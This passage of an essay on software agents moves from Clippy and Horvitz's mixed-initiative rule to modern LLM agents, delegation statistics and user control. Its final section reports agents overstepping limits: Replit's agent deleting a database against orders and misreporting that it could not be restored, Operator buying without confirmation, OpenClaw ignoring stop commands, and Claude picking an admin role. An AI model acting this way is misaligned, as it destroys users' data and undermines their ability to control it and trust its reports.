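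The experts could identify users' goals, though sometimes only after initial confusion, and they were usually unsure what advice would help. Bad advice was surprisingly harmful. Users read it carefully and began trying out the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their problem. The expert then saw them using the feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice the experts became more cautious. They broke their advice into small steps and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

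If human experts had this much trouble, a program of the 1990s was unlikely to do better. The experiment also showed that users may follow suggestions they didn't want, so a company's count of accepted suggestions may overstate how many people wanted.

The Lumiere prototype for Excel looked for the kinds of evidence the experts had used, such as a user searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, undoing an action, or opening a dialog box and closing it at once. None of these signs is conclusive, since a user may pause because they are stuck or because the phone has rung. The prototype therefore combined them in a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link possible causes to what a program can detect. It covered about 40 problems and gave less weight to older actions. It estimated which help the user needed and, separately, how likely the user was to want any help at that moment.

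If the second estimate passed a threshold, a small window appeared with advice. The user set the threshold with a slider that was always in the window. In *Lumiere Project*, an online account of the research, Horvitz called the slider a "volume control" for interruptions. People could keep typing while the window was open. If they ignored it, it disappeared with the words "Sorry for the Bother...", and the prototype did not offer help again until its estimate of the most likely topics changed.

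### What Office 97 left out

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, recalls in *042. Clippy*, a chapter of Hardcore Software, that people who got stuck would go down the hall to find the office "guru". Customers also wrote to ask for features that the programs already had. The Office team therefore decided to build an assistant into the software to do the guru's job. Maes had also argued for agents by comparing them to human helpers, but Microsoft gave its helper a face.

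The Office Assistant could reason about many more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program. But according to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting record of the user's skills and used only a few simple, recent actions. It did not combine those actions with the words of a user's question. It also left out the calculation of when to step in, so the Bayesian part ran only when someone asked for help.

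The unasked tips came from a simpler set of rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz writes that his group was concerned when it heard of this plan because it expected the tips to distract people. The most notorious rule applied when someone opened a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. The paper clip then remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. Sinofsky calls this "really *the* mistake". Anyone who accepted the offer of help got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

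When someone typed "Dear Anna", the rule was probably right nearly every time that they were writing a letter. But they had also just shown that they knew how to begin one, and recognising the task did not establish that they wanted help with it.

Sinofsky and the researchers drew different lessons. Sinofsky thought the artificial intelligence was inadequate because Office had so many commands that the software had too many decisions to make. He was hurt when the researcher who had contributed the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that Office had not used enough of it. The researcher had a point about timing, since Office 97 never used the Bayesian method to decide when to interrupt. But the full version might still have failed. Horvitz and his colleagues did not report comparing the two versions in tests with ordinary users, and their own experts had found the job difficult.

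### The complaints and the withdrawal

Microsoft began testing the character in several countries in 1994, and Sinofsky says that people praised it more often than most would now believe. Technical users were much less keen. Some wanted to turn it off at once, and others thought it might suit somebody else. But a person in a test sees a tip only once or twice, whereas the paper clip appeared whenever an Office user began a letter, according to WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001).

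Microsoft (2001) announced in April that Office XP would come with the Assistant turned off, though people could turn it back on. A product manager said Office XP was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. The company also sponsored a website where people could complain about the character, and WNYC broadcast some of the complaints, including one from a man who threatened to quit if it popped up again. Complaints gathered for an advertising campaign are not a fair sample, but InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP’s Usability With Web Campaign* also criticized the paper clip for appearing unasked and at bad moments, such as when a writer was on deadline. The journalist James Fallows wrote in 2000 that Microsoft had made him sign an agreement not to reveal who had created Clippy, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s ‘Clippy’ to pitch in for new Office* (2001). Microsoft removed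 the Assistant in Office 2007, according to Encyc's *Office Assistant*.

People disliked more than the interruptions, so all this isn't a clear victory for Shneiderman. Luke Swartz, a student at Stanford, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment to find out whether the idea or the execution was at fault. *Why People Hate the Paperclip* reported that people's responses could depend on an agent's label, on whether it looked like a character, and on its manners, including whether it told jokes. Swartz called the default character "almost a textbook case of what not to do", according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. In a later experiment, described in Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper had humanlike features. The researchers thought that such a helper made players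 feel less autonomous. Microsoft introduced the face and the interruptions together, so we can't tell from the Assistant's failure how much each of them mattered.

Word had another feature that acted without being asked, but this one had no face. From 1995, it put a wavy red line under words it did not recognise. The line was often wrong, especially about names, but it did not cover anything on the screen or require an answer, so the writer could deal with it later. Microsoft kept the feature, and other companies copied it. People will evidently tolerate a program that acts unasked and makes frequent mistakes, provided the mistakes are easy to ignore.

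### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) begins with the debate between supporters of agents and supporters of direct manipulation, and proposes combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may start an action, so the designer needs a rule for when the software should. Horvitz's rule is to compare the expected benefit of acting with that of doing nothing.

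Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. A wanted action leaves the user better off by an amount b than if the software had done nothing, and an unwanted one leaves the user worse off by an amount a. The average benefit of acting is then:

p × b − (1 − p) × a

The software should act if this is greater than zero, which means:

p > a ÷ (a + b)

(Horvitz used four values, for acting and not acting when the user does and doesn't want the action. Here a and b are the differences between them, and only their ratio affects the threshold.)

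Suppose an e-mail mentions a meeting, and a program could open the user's calendar. If the user wants the calendar, opening it saves 0.6 minutes. If not, the user loses 0.8 minutes closing it and getting back to the message. Opening the calendar therefore saves time on average only if the probability that the user wants it is above 0.8 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.57. Now suppose the program would also send an invitation, and a mistaken one takes 6 minutes to put right. If the benefit is still 0.6 minutes, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.91. At a probability of 70%, the program should open the calendar but not send the invitation.

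The formula shows why Maes was wise to concentrate on tasks in which errors do little harm. As *a* approaches zero, so does the threshold, and even a poor guess becomes worth offering. Designers can therefore make automation more useful either by improving the guesses, which is difficult, or by making wrong guesses easier to dismiss or undo. The second approach is often much easier, and Shneiderman had been recommending it all along.

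The software can also ask. If answering a question takes 0.1 minutes, asking about the calendar saves 0.5 minutes when the answer is yes and wastes 0.1 when it is no. By the same formula, asking is better than waiting if p is above 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. Compared with asking, acting immediately saves another 0.1 minutes if the guess is right but wastes another 0.7 if it is wrong, so it is better only if p is above 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%. The program should therefore wait when p is below about 17%, act when it is above 87.5%, and ask in between. Maes's mail agent also had two thresholds, but its owner had to choose them without a formula.

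Horvitz tried out the rule in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or arrange a meeting. It had learned from about 1,000 sorted messages and continued to learn from its user. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed a likely week instead of guessing. People took longer to be ready for the calendar when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Users could change the thresholds, enter their own values for the outcomes, or turn off the automatic part. Horvitz reported no test of whether LookOut saved them time.

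The rule is elegant, but a designer has to know a and b, which vary. Horvitz recognised that an interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task. His basic calculation also treats every decision separately, although the tenth unwanted offer of the day is surely more annoying than the first. Worse, from Shneiderman's point of view, users cannot see p. When a program acts at exactly the 57% threshold, it is wrong 43% of the time. This may be reasonable on average, but users cannot tell why the calendar opens for one message and not for a similar one, so the program can be unpredictable even when it follows the rule perfectly.

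### Experiments on menus that change

Two laboratory experiments tested how much that unpredictability matters. Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere (2004) asked 27 people to select commands from three kinds of menu, each with four items in a separate section at the top. Those four items never changed in the static menu, users chose them in the adaptable menu, and the software chose them in the adaptive menu from the commands the person had used often or recently.

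People were significantly faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one. Under some conditions, they were also faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, and most participants liked the adaptable menu best. These results support Shneiderman's warning against adaptive menus.

Krzysztof Gajos and four colleagues (2008) varied predictability and accuracy separately. Their 23 participants used a program with an extra toolbar of buttons that the software predicted they would need next. The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable version, it showed the most recently used buttons, a rule that people could work out. In the other version, its choices were much harder to foresee. Greater accuracy and greater predictability both made people more satisfied, but accuracy had the stronger effect on how fast they worked and how much they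 used the toolbar, which the researchers had not expected.

This supports Maes, but a rise in accuracy from 50% to 70% can't be compared in size with the switch from a puzzling rule to an obvious one, because the two have no common scale. A larger improvement in predictability might have had a larger effect. The experiments also differed in what the software predicted and how it displayed its predictions, so the second one doesn't contradict the first.

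Participants in short laboratory tasks select the commands that the experimenter tells them to, so they have no train of thought of their own for the software to interrupt. They also use a menu for only an hour or so, when they might otherwise use it for years. Over a longer period, a static menu could work better because people would learn where everything is and stop looking, but an adaptive menu could also work better because the software would have more to learn from. It's hard to tell from an hour's use which effect would matter more.

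McGrenere, Ronald Baecker and Kellogg Booth (2002) had run a somewhat more realistic test, in which twenty people used a modified version of Microsoft Word in their everyday work. It let them switch between the full set of menus and a smaller set they had chosen themselves. They felt more in control and more satisfied with it than with Word's own menus, which adapted automatically by hiding rarely used commands. Shneiderman's specific warning about menus was right, and Microsoft gave up the adaptive menus in Word 2007, when it replaced most of the menus with a fixed ribbon of buttons.

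### Proactive assistants since 2025

Language models have made the guesses much better and revived interest in mixed-initiative design. For their 2025 workshop, Dinakar and colleagues took the position that fixing the models' unpredictable outputs and lack of transparency would take better interface design as well as better algorithms. In a lecture for a 2026 course, Mutlu called Horvitz's paper "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems" and asked students when a system should act and what happens if the timing is wrong.

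Programming tools provide most of the evidence so far. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, displays suggested code in grey as the programmer types. Pressing a key accepts it, and typing on makes it go away. In 2023 GitHub reported that programmers accepted about 30% of the suggestions. The Office Assistant would have been lucky to survive with such a record, but Copilot became very popular. If 30% of the suggestions are useful, then by Horvitz's rule they are worth showing on average as long as ignoring a bad one costs less than about 43% of what a good one saves. Reading a line of grey text takes a second or two, so this is easy to believe. (Some programmers accept code that they then have to repair, much as the Excel users followed bad advice, so acceptance overstates usefulness.)

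More active help can be more disruptive. For a study published in 2025, Kevin Pu and colleagues built Codellaborator, a programming assistant that started conversations when it detected a suitable moment. Eighteen people used three versions. One answered only typed requests, another also took the initiative, and the third added signs of what the assistant was doing and which part of the code it was working on. People worked more efficiently with the two proactive versions than with the first, but the assistant also interrupted their work. The added signs reduced the disruption. They made the assistant easier to follow without making it less active, which is close to what both Maes and Shneiderman had asked for in 1997.

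A five-day field study by Nadine Kuo and colleagues (2026) gives the clearest evidence on timing. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code during their normal work, and the researchers examined 229 of its suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived at a natural break, such as just after they had recorded a finished change in the project's history, and dismissed 62% of those that arrived in the middle of a task, such as after they had declined an edit. They also understood well-timed suggestions faster than help they had requested (45 seconds versus 101).

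These figures fit what Horvitz found with LookOut, but they probably exaggerate the effect of timing. A developer who has just turned down one suggestion may be annoyed with the assistant, and might dismiss the next one at any time of day. People may also request help mainly with harder problems, which take longer to understand. Five days is too short to find out whether fifteen developers would keep such a feature switched on.

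Another way to avoid bad timing is to wait until the user comes back. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which makes ChatGPT research topics overnight and present the results as cards in the morning. The Lumiere prototype had similarly kept track of the problems a person seemed to have with Excel and recommended reading at the end of the session. A card takes almost no effort to ignore, but a selection prepared overnight can't help with a problem that comes up later in the day.

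### Initiative or predictability

Maes correctly predicted that agents would be very useful where errors do little harm. She also expected people to welcome software that takes the initiative, and they have, though in a different form. The successful examples mostly underline a word or complete a line, and users hardly notice them as help. There is much less evidence that people welcome the over-the-shoulder helper she described in 1997. The new programming assistants come close to it, but whether that version of her prediction will hold is still unsettled.

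Shneiderman predicted that occasional wrong guesses would quickly make users distrust software. The prediction was wrong as a general rule, but it was much more accurate for software that interrupts users or moves things around, as the Office Assistant and the adaptive menus did. People seem to need to know what will happen if they ignore a suggestion. If they know that nothing will happen, they don't much mind being unable to predict the suggestion itself.

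A long field trial could show whether this also holds for larger tasks. Several hundred office workers, randomly split into three groups, would use the same language-model assistant for a year. In the first group, the assistant would help only on request. In the second, it would offer help at fixed, obvious moments, such as when the user closed a document. In the third, Horvitz's rule would determine when it offered help. Everyone could turn the offers off. The researchers would measure how long people took to do their ordinary work, including time spent correcting the assistant, and how many still had the offers on at the end of the year.

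If the last group worked fastest and kept the offers on, Maes would be right that people welcome initiative even when they cannot predict it. If many in that group turned the offers off while the group with fixed moments kept them, the result would favour Shneiderman, even if the last group had been faster at first. The researchers should also keep the assistant faceless, or they could not tell whether people had rejected its timing or its personality.

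## Delegation to language-model agents

Maes's central forecast was that people would have to delegate tasks to software. Spam filters had fulfilled a strict reading of that forecast by 2007, but their users don't have to describe the task. Most people had no product that could carry out errands or office work from a request in their own words until language-model agents went on sale around 2025.

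### From a goal to a click

A large language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, the harness, which carries out actions specified in that text and reports the results to the model. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), a study of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, describes a cycle of thinking, acting and observing. One of its examples is a user's request to unsubscribe from promotional e-mails that arrive more than twice a month.

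A model might plan to search the mailbox for promotions, count them by sender and follow the unsubscribe links from the most frequent senders. It then writes a search command, a type of "tool call". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. If an unsubscribe link leads to a page that requires a password, the model can change the plan, perhaps by blocking that sender instead. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes, gets stuck or needs input from the user.

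*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways an agent can use a web page. The harness can give the model a text version with a number attached to each button and box, and the model replies with an instruction such as "click" and the number 1582. Or the harness can give the model a screenshot, and the model replies with the coordinates to click. Some agents combine the two.

Language-model agents that read screens fulfil Maes's claim that an agent would operate an application as its user does, though about 18 years after the 2007 cut-off. Unlike the calendar agent from Maes's lab, they can at least try to use any website. They also avoid much of the vocabulary problem that Nwana and Ndumu described in 1999, because they can read pages written for people.

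The agents that people use most, however, usually work through text rather than by clicking. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, points out that competing programming agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have all settled on text. Many run in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Language models produce text, and commands and program files consist of text, so the agent has no picture to interpret. Direct manipulation replaced typed commands partly because people found commands hard to remember, but now the model supplies them. De Masi's explanation is plausible, but he offers no experiment to test it and says that one is needed.

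Language-model agents also differ from the agents of the 1990s in the information they draw on. Maes's mail agent learned only its owner's habits, so it could not have planned a one-time trip. A language-model agent can attempt the trip on its first day because its model was trained on text by millions of people, but it may have no information about the traveller. The first language-model agents shared this weakness with Negroponte's Einstein, who was clever but unfamiliar with the person he was supposed to help.

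### How much people delegate

Most of the usage figures come from companies that sell agents. For example, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, analysed the use of Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI built Codex for programming and now also offers it for other work.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. But in June, fewer than 1% of the people using ChatGPT or Codex on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days. The share was 17.3% among users in organisations, and almost everybody at OpenAI used it. Since ChatGPT has more than a billion users, even a fraction of 1% could be several million people. The figures leave out some delegation, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run programs.

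Codex accounted for a much larger share of output than of users. It produced 63.3% of the text that organisations' users generated with the two products. This measure exaggerates how common delegation is, because a few heavy users produce most of the output and an agent generates a lot of text while it works. Use also varied by occupation. The average engineer in an organisation got 26.8% of their output from Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average person in a legal role.

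People who use Codex are giving it larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated those hours from a small sample of accounts, and the figures count requests whether or not people used the results.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that people are delegating more. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, the company said that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the service the company sells to developers, far more than any other field.

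Comet's users were more interested in everyday tasks. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* reports that from July to October 2025, 55% of requests to the agent were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises, the kind of delegation Maes now worries about.

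These percentages describe people who had already chosen an unusual browser, so they don't show how common such delegation is in general. In the study, people who joined in July made nine times as many agent requests on average as those who joined in October. The July group was probably keener, but it also had fifteen weeks to make requests instead of three. Most published studies cover American platforms, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out, so people in China may delegate quite differently.

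### When delegation pays

A simple calculation helps explain why programmers delegate so much more than other people. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. Stating it to an agent takes 3 minutes, checking the result takes 7, and a failure costs 120 minutes to put right. The expected cost of delegating is:

time to state + time to check + (failure rate × cost of a failure)

At a failure rate of 5%, delegating takes an average of 3 + 7 + 0.05 × 120 = 16 minutes, which saves 24 minutes. At 40%, it takes 3 + 7 + 0.4 × 120 = 58 minutes, so working by hand is faster. The two methods take the same time on average at a failure rate of 25%, because 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25.

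The time lost to each failure matters as much as how often the agent fails. If the person can throw away a bad result and do the task by hand, a failure takes up only 40 minutes, and delegation saves time on average until the failure rate reaches 75%. An undo command can therefore make an agent that fails half the time worth using, for the same reason that it makes a poor guess worth offering under Horvitz's rule.

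Even a reliable agent may save no time if the task is hard to describe or the result is hard to check. Suppose someone needs 15 minutes to explain which flights they would accept and 20 minutes to compare the agent's choice with the alternatives. If a 5% failure rate adds an expected 6 minutes, the total is 41 minutes, slightly longer than booking by hand.

Skipping the check saves 7 minutes in the original example, but it loses time overall if it raises the failure rate by more than about 6 percentage points (7 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.06). New users have little idea what the failure rate is. The calculation also leaves out how people feel about the task. Some will delegate their expenses even if it saves no time, much as Maes leaves her car to a mechanic.

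### Why programmers delegate most

Programming suits delegation well because automatic tests can catch many errors in seconds, and programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change. De Masi cites a study estimating that 15% to 23% of more than 129,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had adopted coding agents.

Coding agents also had better material to learn from. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, observe that public code repositories record each step of a program's development, including corrections. Law and medicine have no comparable public record of how people did the work. Companies are trying to collect such records in other occupations, so coding agents' advantage may shrink.

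Agents' progress in programming doesn't fully carry over to other uses of a computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary software and groups the tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Agents had serious difficulty with 76.3% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, but also with 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Many of the short tasks were easy for people but required the agent to perceive details on the screen and respond to them.

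Programmers may use AI heavily without saving time. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR then began a larger trial with newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that returning participants took about 18% less time with AI. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more.

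METR did not trust the newer result, because many programmers had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated AI's benefit. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence for Maes's prediction, though the first trial showed that people can become attached to a tool that does not save them time.

Saving time on individual tasks may also add little to final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Johnston and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do afterwards. If an agent writes code three times as fast, someone still has to review it and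 decide whether customers want it.

Some programmers have also reported overload, burnout and a loss of "flow", the absorbed state that attracts many people to programming, according to Unger and Narayanan. Flow depends on immediate feedback, which an agent that works alone for 20 minutes cannot provide. Shneiderman's side seems to have been right that such programmers want a sense of accomplishment, but they kept delegating anyway.

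### What novices found difficult

Maes wanted agents for people without training, so a study of novices is a fairer test of her argument than figures about programmers. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed 102 products that companies marketed as agents, then watched 31 people use two of them, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. None had used an agent before, but 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily.

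Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked and later rated the agents on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus.

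These are good scores, and most people completed their tasks reasonably well. But the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do, and some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty. Almost nobody was ready to present Manus's slides without editing them.

Shome and colleagues identified five barriers to using the agents well. Participants did not know what an agent could do, so they hesitated over their first request. The agents asked for things that required trust, such as account passwords, before participants had reason to trust them. The agents did not adjust to how involved each person wanted to be. They produced too much commentary, which one participant called "non-stop spewing". They also failed to detect their own limits and could repeat an action that was not working.

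Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed themselves or their computer's security settings. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Another wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails".

Newer agents probably freeze less often. People's difficulty in saying what they want is likely to last longer, because it comes from them as well as the software. Several participants preferred to choose their own flights because they could not easily explain how they would weigh a convenient departure against an extra stop or frequent flyer miles. Others wanted to edit a slide themselves instead of describing what was wrong with it. In terms of the cost example, stating and checking the task took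 them too long. Shneiderman's sliders and buttons would have helped them with these decisions.

### Browsers, shopping and personal agents

OpenAI tried to bring agents to a wider public with Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, which it released in October 2025. Atlas ran only on Macs. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* promised versions for Windows, iPhones and Android phones "soon", but OpenAI never released them. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

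Atlas was less popular than Comet, a similar browser. The security company HUMAN Security estimated that Comet accounted for about 47% of web traffic from agents in May 2026 and Atlas for 20.3%, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*. In BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), however, a member of the browser team said Atlas was closed because persuading people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the browser they already used. The closure is therefore weak evidence against delegation and better evidence that people want an agent alongside their familiar visible interface, as Maes had imagined in 1997.

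Shopping is a common example in advertisements for agents, but people are more willing to let an agent look for products than buy them. Searching for products and filtering the results made up 6% of requests to Comet's agent, and buying was not among its most common tasks. According to the technology newsletter Newcomer, a co-founder of the financial company Chime said at an industry event in September 2026 that consumers were not yet comfortable letting AI buy things for them. Another founder said his agent had booked three nights in a luxury hotel in Tokyo when he had only asked for help finding a hotel.

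This caution is consistent with the calculation, because a mistaken purchase does more harm than a mistaken search result. Businesses may find large purchases easier to delegate, because they already have purchasing rules and people to enforce them. At the same event, one company's chief executive said that a customer had used an agent to make a $300,000 purchase by credit card. This is weak evidence of a trend, since it is a single sale reported by someone who profits from agents.

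The personal agents of autumn 2026 are closer to what Maes described than any earlier product. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, promises an agent that works around the clock, learns its user's preferences from feedback and sometimes delivers work before the user thinks of asking. On paper, Dots has all four of Maes's properties. (OpenAI also advertises it with colourful plush characters, which she had said an agent did not need.)

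When Dots has no assigned task, it researches on its own but can only read, so it can't send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. This resembles Horvitz's advice to act unasked only where a mistake would do little harm. The agent stumbled several times during its launch demonstration, and it is too new for anyone to know how well it works in ordinary use.

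Its main rival is Muse, from Meta. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Muse app about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Downloads indicate interest, but they don't measure how many people gave the agent a second task. Cost may limit the market. One founder estimated that running such an agent costs about $10 a day, or $300 a month, and consumers rarely pay that much for software.

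Jean-Denis Greze, the founder of the start-up Town, made a much bolder forecast at the September event. He predicted that within a year people would spend 40% of their digital time at work using an assistant instead of opening apps and websites directly, and 90% within five years. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he gave dates. Reaching 40% would be a large change, since most of the organisational users in OpenAI's study had not used Codex once in a month.

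### Nielsen's audit

Nielsen (2026) scored his own predictions from the 1990s, including several about delegation, on a scale from 0% to 100%. He used whole tables of predictions, which prevented him from choosing only the successful ones. The average score was about 71% for both the 12 predictions in his 1993 paper and the 11 in *The Anti-Mac Interface* (1996).

He gave a perfect score to his prediction that computers would interpret what users want instead of following their commands literally. He gave 95% to the prediction that language would be the main interface, and 90% to the prediction that users and computers would share control. He gave only 60% to his prediction that users and computers would stop taking turns, since a chatbot still waits for its user to finish. The prediction about expert users received 25%.

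Nielsen admits that grading his own work is a conflict of interest, and he invites readers to change the scores. His rules are also generous. He did not deduct points for being thirty years late, and several predictions overlap, so software that works out what its user wants earns credit under both the computer's role and shared control. The 71% average therefore measures how well he foresaw the general direction rather than the timing.

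The 25% for expert users may be too harsh in the case of agents. Nielsen supports it with a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% for the newest and least skilled. But those workers had help from the software while still dealing with customers themselves. So far, the people who delegate whole tasks are mostly engineers. Delegating takes them less effort because they know how to describe the work and can tell when the result is wrong. Nielsen accepts that the most advanced agent tools reward expertise.

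Nielsen also argues, in Shneiderman's favour, that designers of agents now need forgiveness, feedback and user control, the Macintosh principles that the Anti-Mac reversed. He sees these principles as safeguards now instead of defaults. A Macintosh user in 1984 could undo a mistake with a file, but an agent's user may not be able to undo an e-mail or a booking, so companies are adding trial runs, saved checkpoints and requests for approval. Gentner and Nielsen had expected a trusted computer to report less, but today's agents report constantly because users do not yet trust them.

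### Whether people had to delegate

Maes correctly predicted the shift toward software that carries out whole tasks for people instead of only making suggestions. Her forecast came true for programming nearly twenty years after the 2007 cut-off. It is still unresolved for shopping, travel and other errands, because most people with access to an agent do not yet use one for them.

She was less successful in predicting how it would happen, and that prediction is best judged "borne out in another form". The agents that succeeded learned mainly from other people's text instead of one person's habits, and they take instructions in ordinary language. Learning about the individual user came later, and companies are only now making it a selling point.

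Her claim that people would *have* to delegate remains the weakest part of the forecast. Some programmers no longer want to work without AI, but they managed without it for decades. She also made the claim about untrained people, but trained people have delegated the most. The untrained majority still mostly points and clicks.

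## Whether users can control an agent, and who answers for it

Delegating a task saves little if nobody notices the software's mistakes. Maes told the IUI audience in 1997 that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. She called this a "wonderful interface-design challenge" and said her group had already found many solutions. A slide from the MIT Media Lab listed the questions of how agents could work without becoming too independent and how designers could satisfy users who want different amounts of control. Shneiderman was less hopeful, arguing that designers believed they were creating something lifelike and smart, while users felt "anxious and unable to control these systems", according to the NZ Herald.

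A user who controls an agent can direct it, limit it, stop it and undo what it has done. People can feel in control without any of these powers, and even a user with all of them can miss a mistake.

Shneiderman's photographs from the Atlanta debate came out blurred because his camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the picture, and Wexelblat, who didn't know this, pointed it towards the stage. The camera used slide film, so nobody saw the mistake until it was too late to retake them. Wexelblat had complete control of the shutter, and presumably felt that he did. In Shneiderman and Maes, Shneiderman drew the lesson that agents don't always do what people expect, and that using them well takes some knowledge. Users can now change a camera's autofocus, which the National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* (2022) lists as an example of a useful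 override.

### Switching automation off and trusting it too much

Shneiderman claimed that pilots who can't tell what an automatic system will do are likely to switch it off in an emergency. People do disable safety equipment. In 1987 a freight train passed a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and a passenger train hit it, killing 16 people. Investigators found that someone had taped over a warning whistle in the freight train's cab. In a review of automation research published in the year of the debate, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this kind of neglect "disuse" and blamed it mainly on false alarms.

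Parasuraman and Riley also described the opposite problem, "misuse", in which people rely on automation too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automatic aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauge information but no aid.

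Reliable automation can make this worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automatic system while doing two other tasks by hand. They detected 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects such findings to Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument that when a machine takes over the routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in if it fails.

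The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, further complicate Shneiderman's claim. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and Boeing had not explained the software in the pilots' manual. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same trouble on the same aircraft, cut power to the motor the software was using, and landed safely. Switching off the automation was the right response, but pilots needed to know what to switch off. The crashes therefore support Shneiderman's demand for predictable systems better than his warning that uncertain operators would abandon helpful systems.

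### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which contained records of about 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it.

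That February, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation before paying.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them without waiting. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. She thought the agent had lost her instruction to wait while condensing the record of a long session.

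Lemkin and Yue had both set limits, but only by giving instructions. An instruction affects what a language model is likely to do, but the agent can still do something else. An agent without permission to delete e-mail can't delete it, whatever the model writes. Yue probably knew more about agents than almost any ordinary customer, but that didn't help her stop this one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it. Such stories spread because they are alarming, so they can't show how often agents exceed their instructions. (Some agents do so because outsiders have planted text for them to read, which is part of the question of whose interests an agent serves.)

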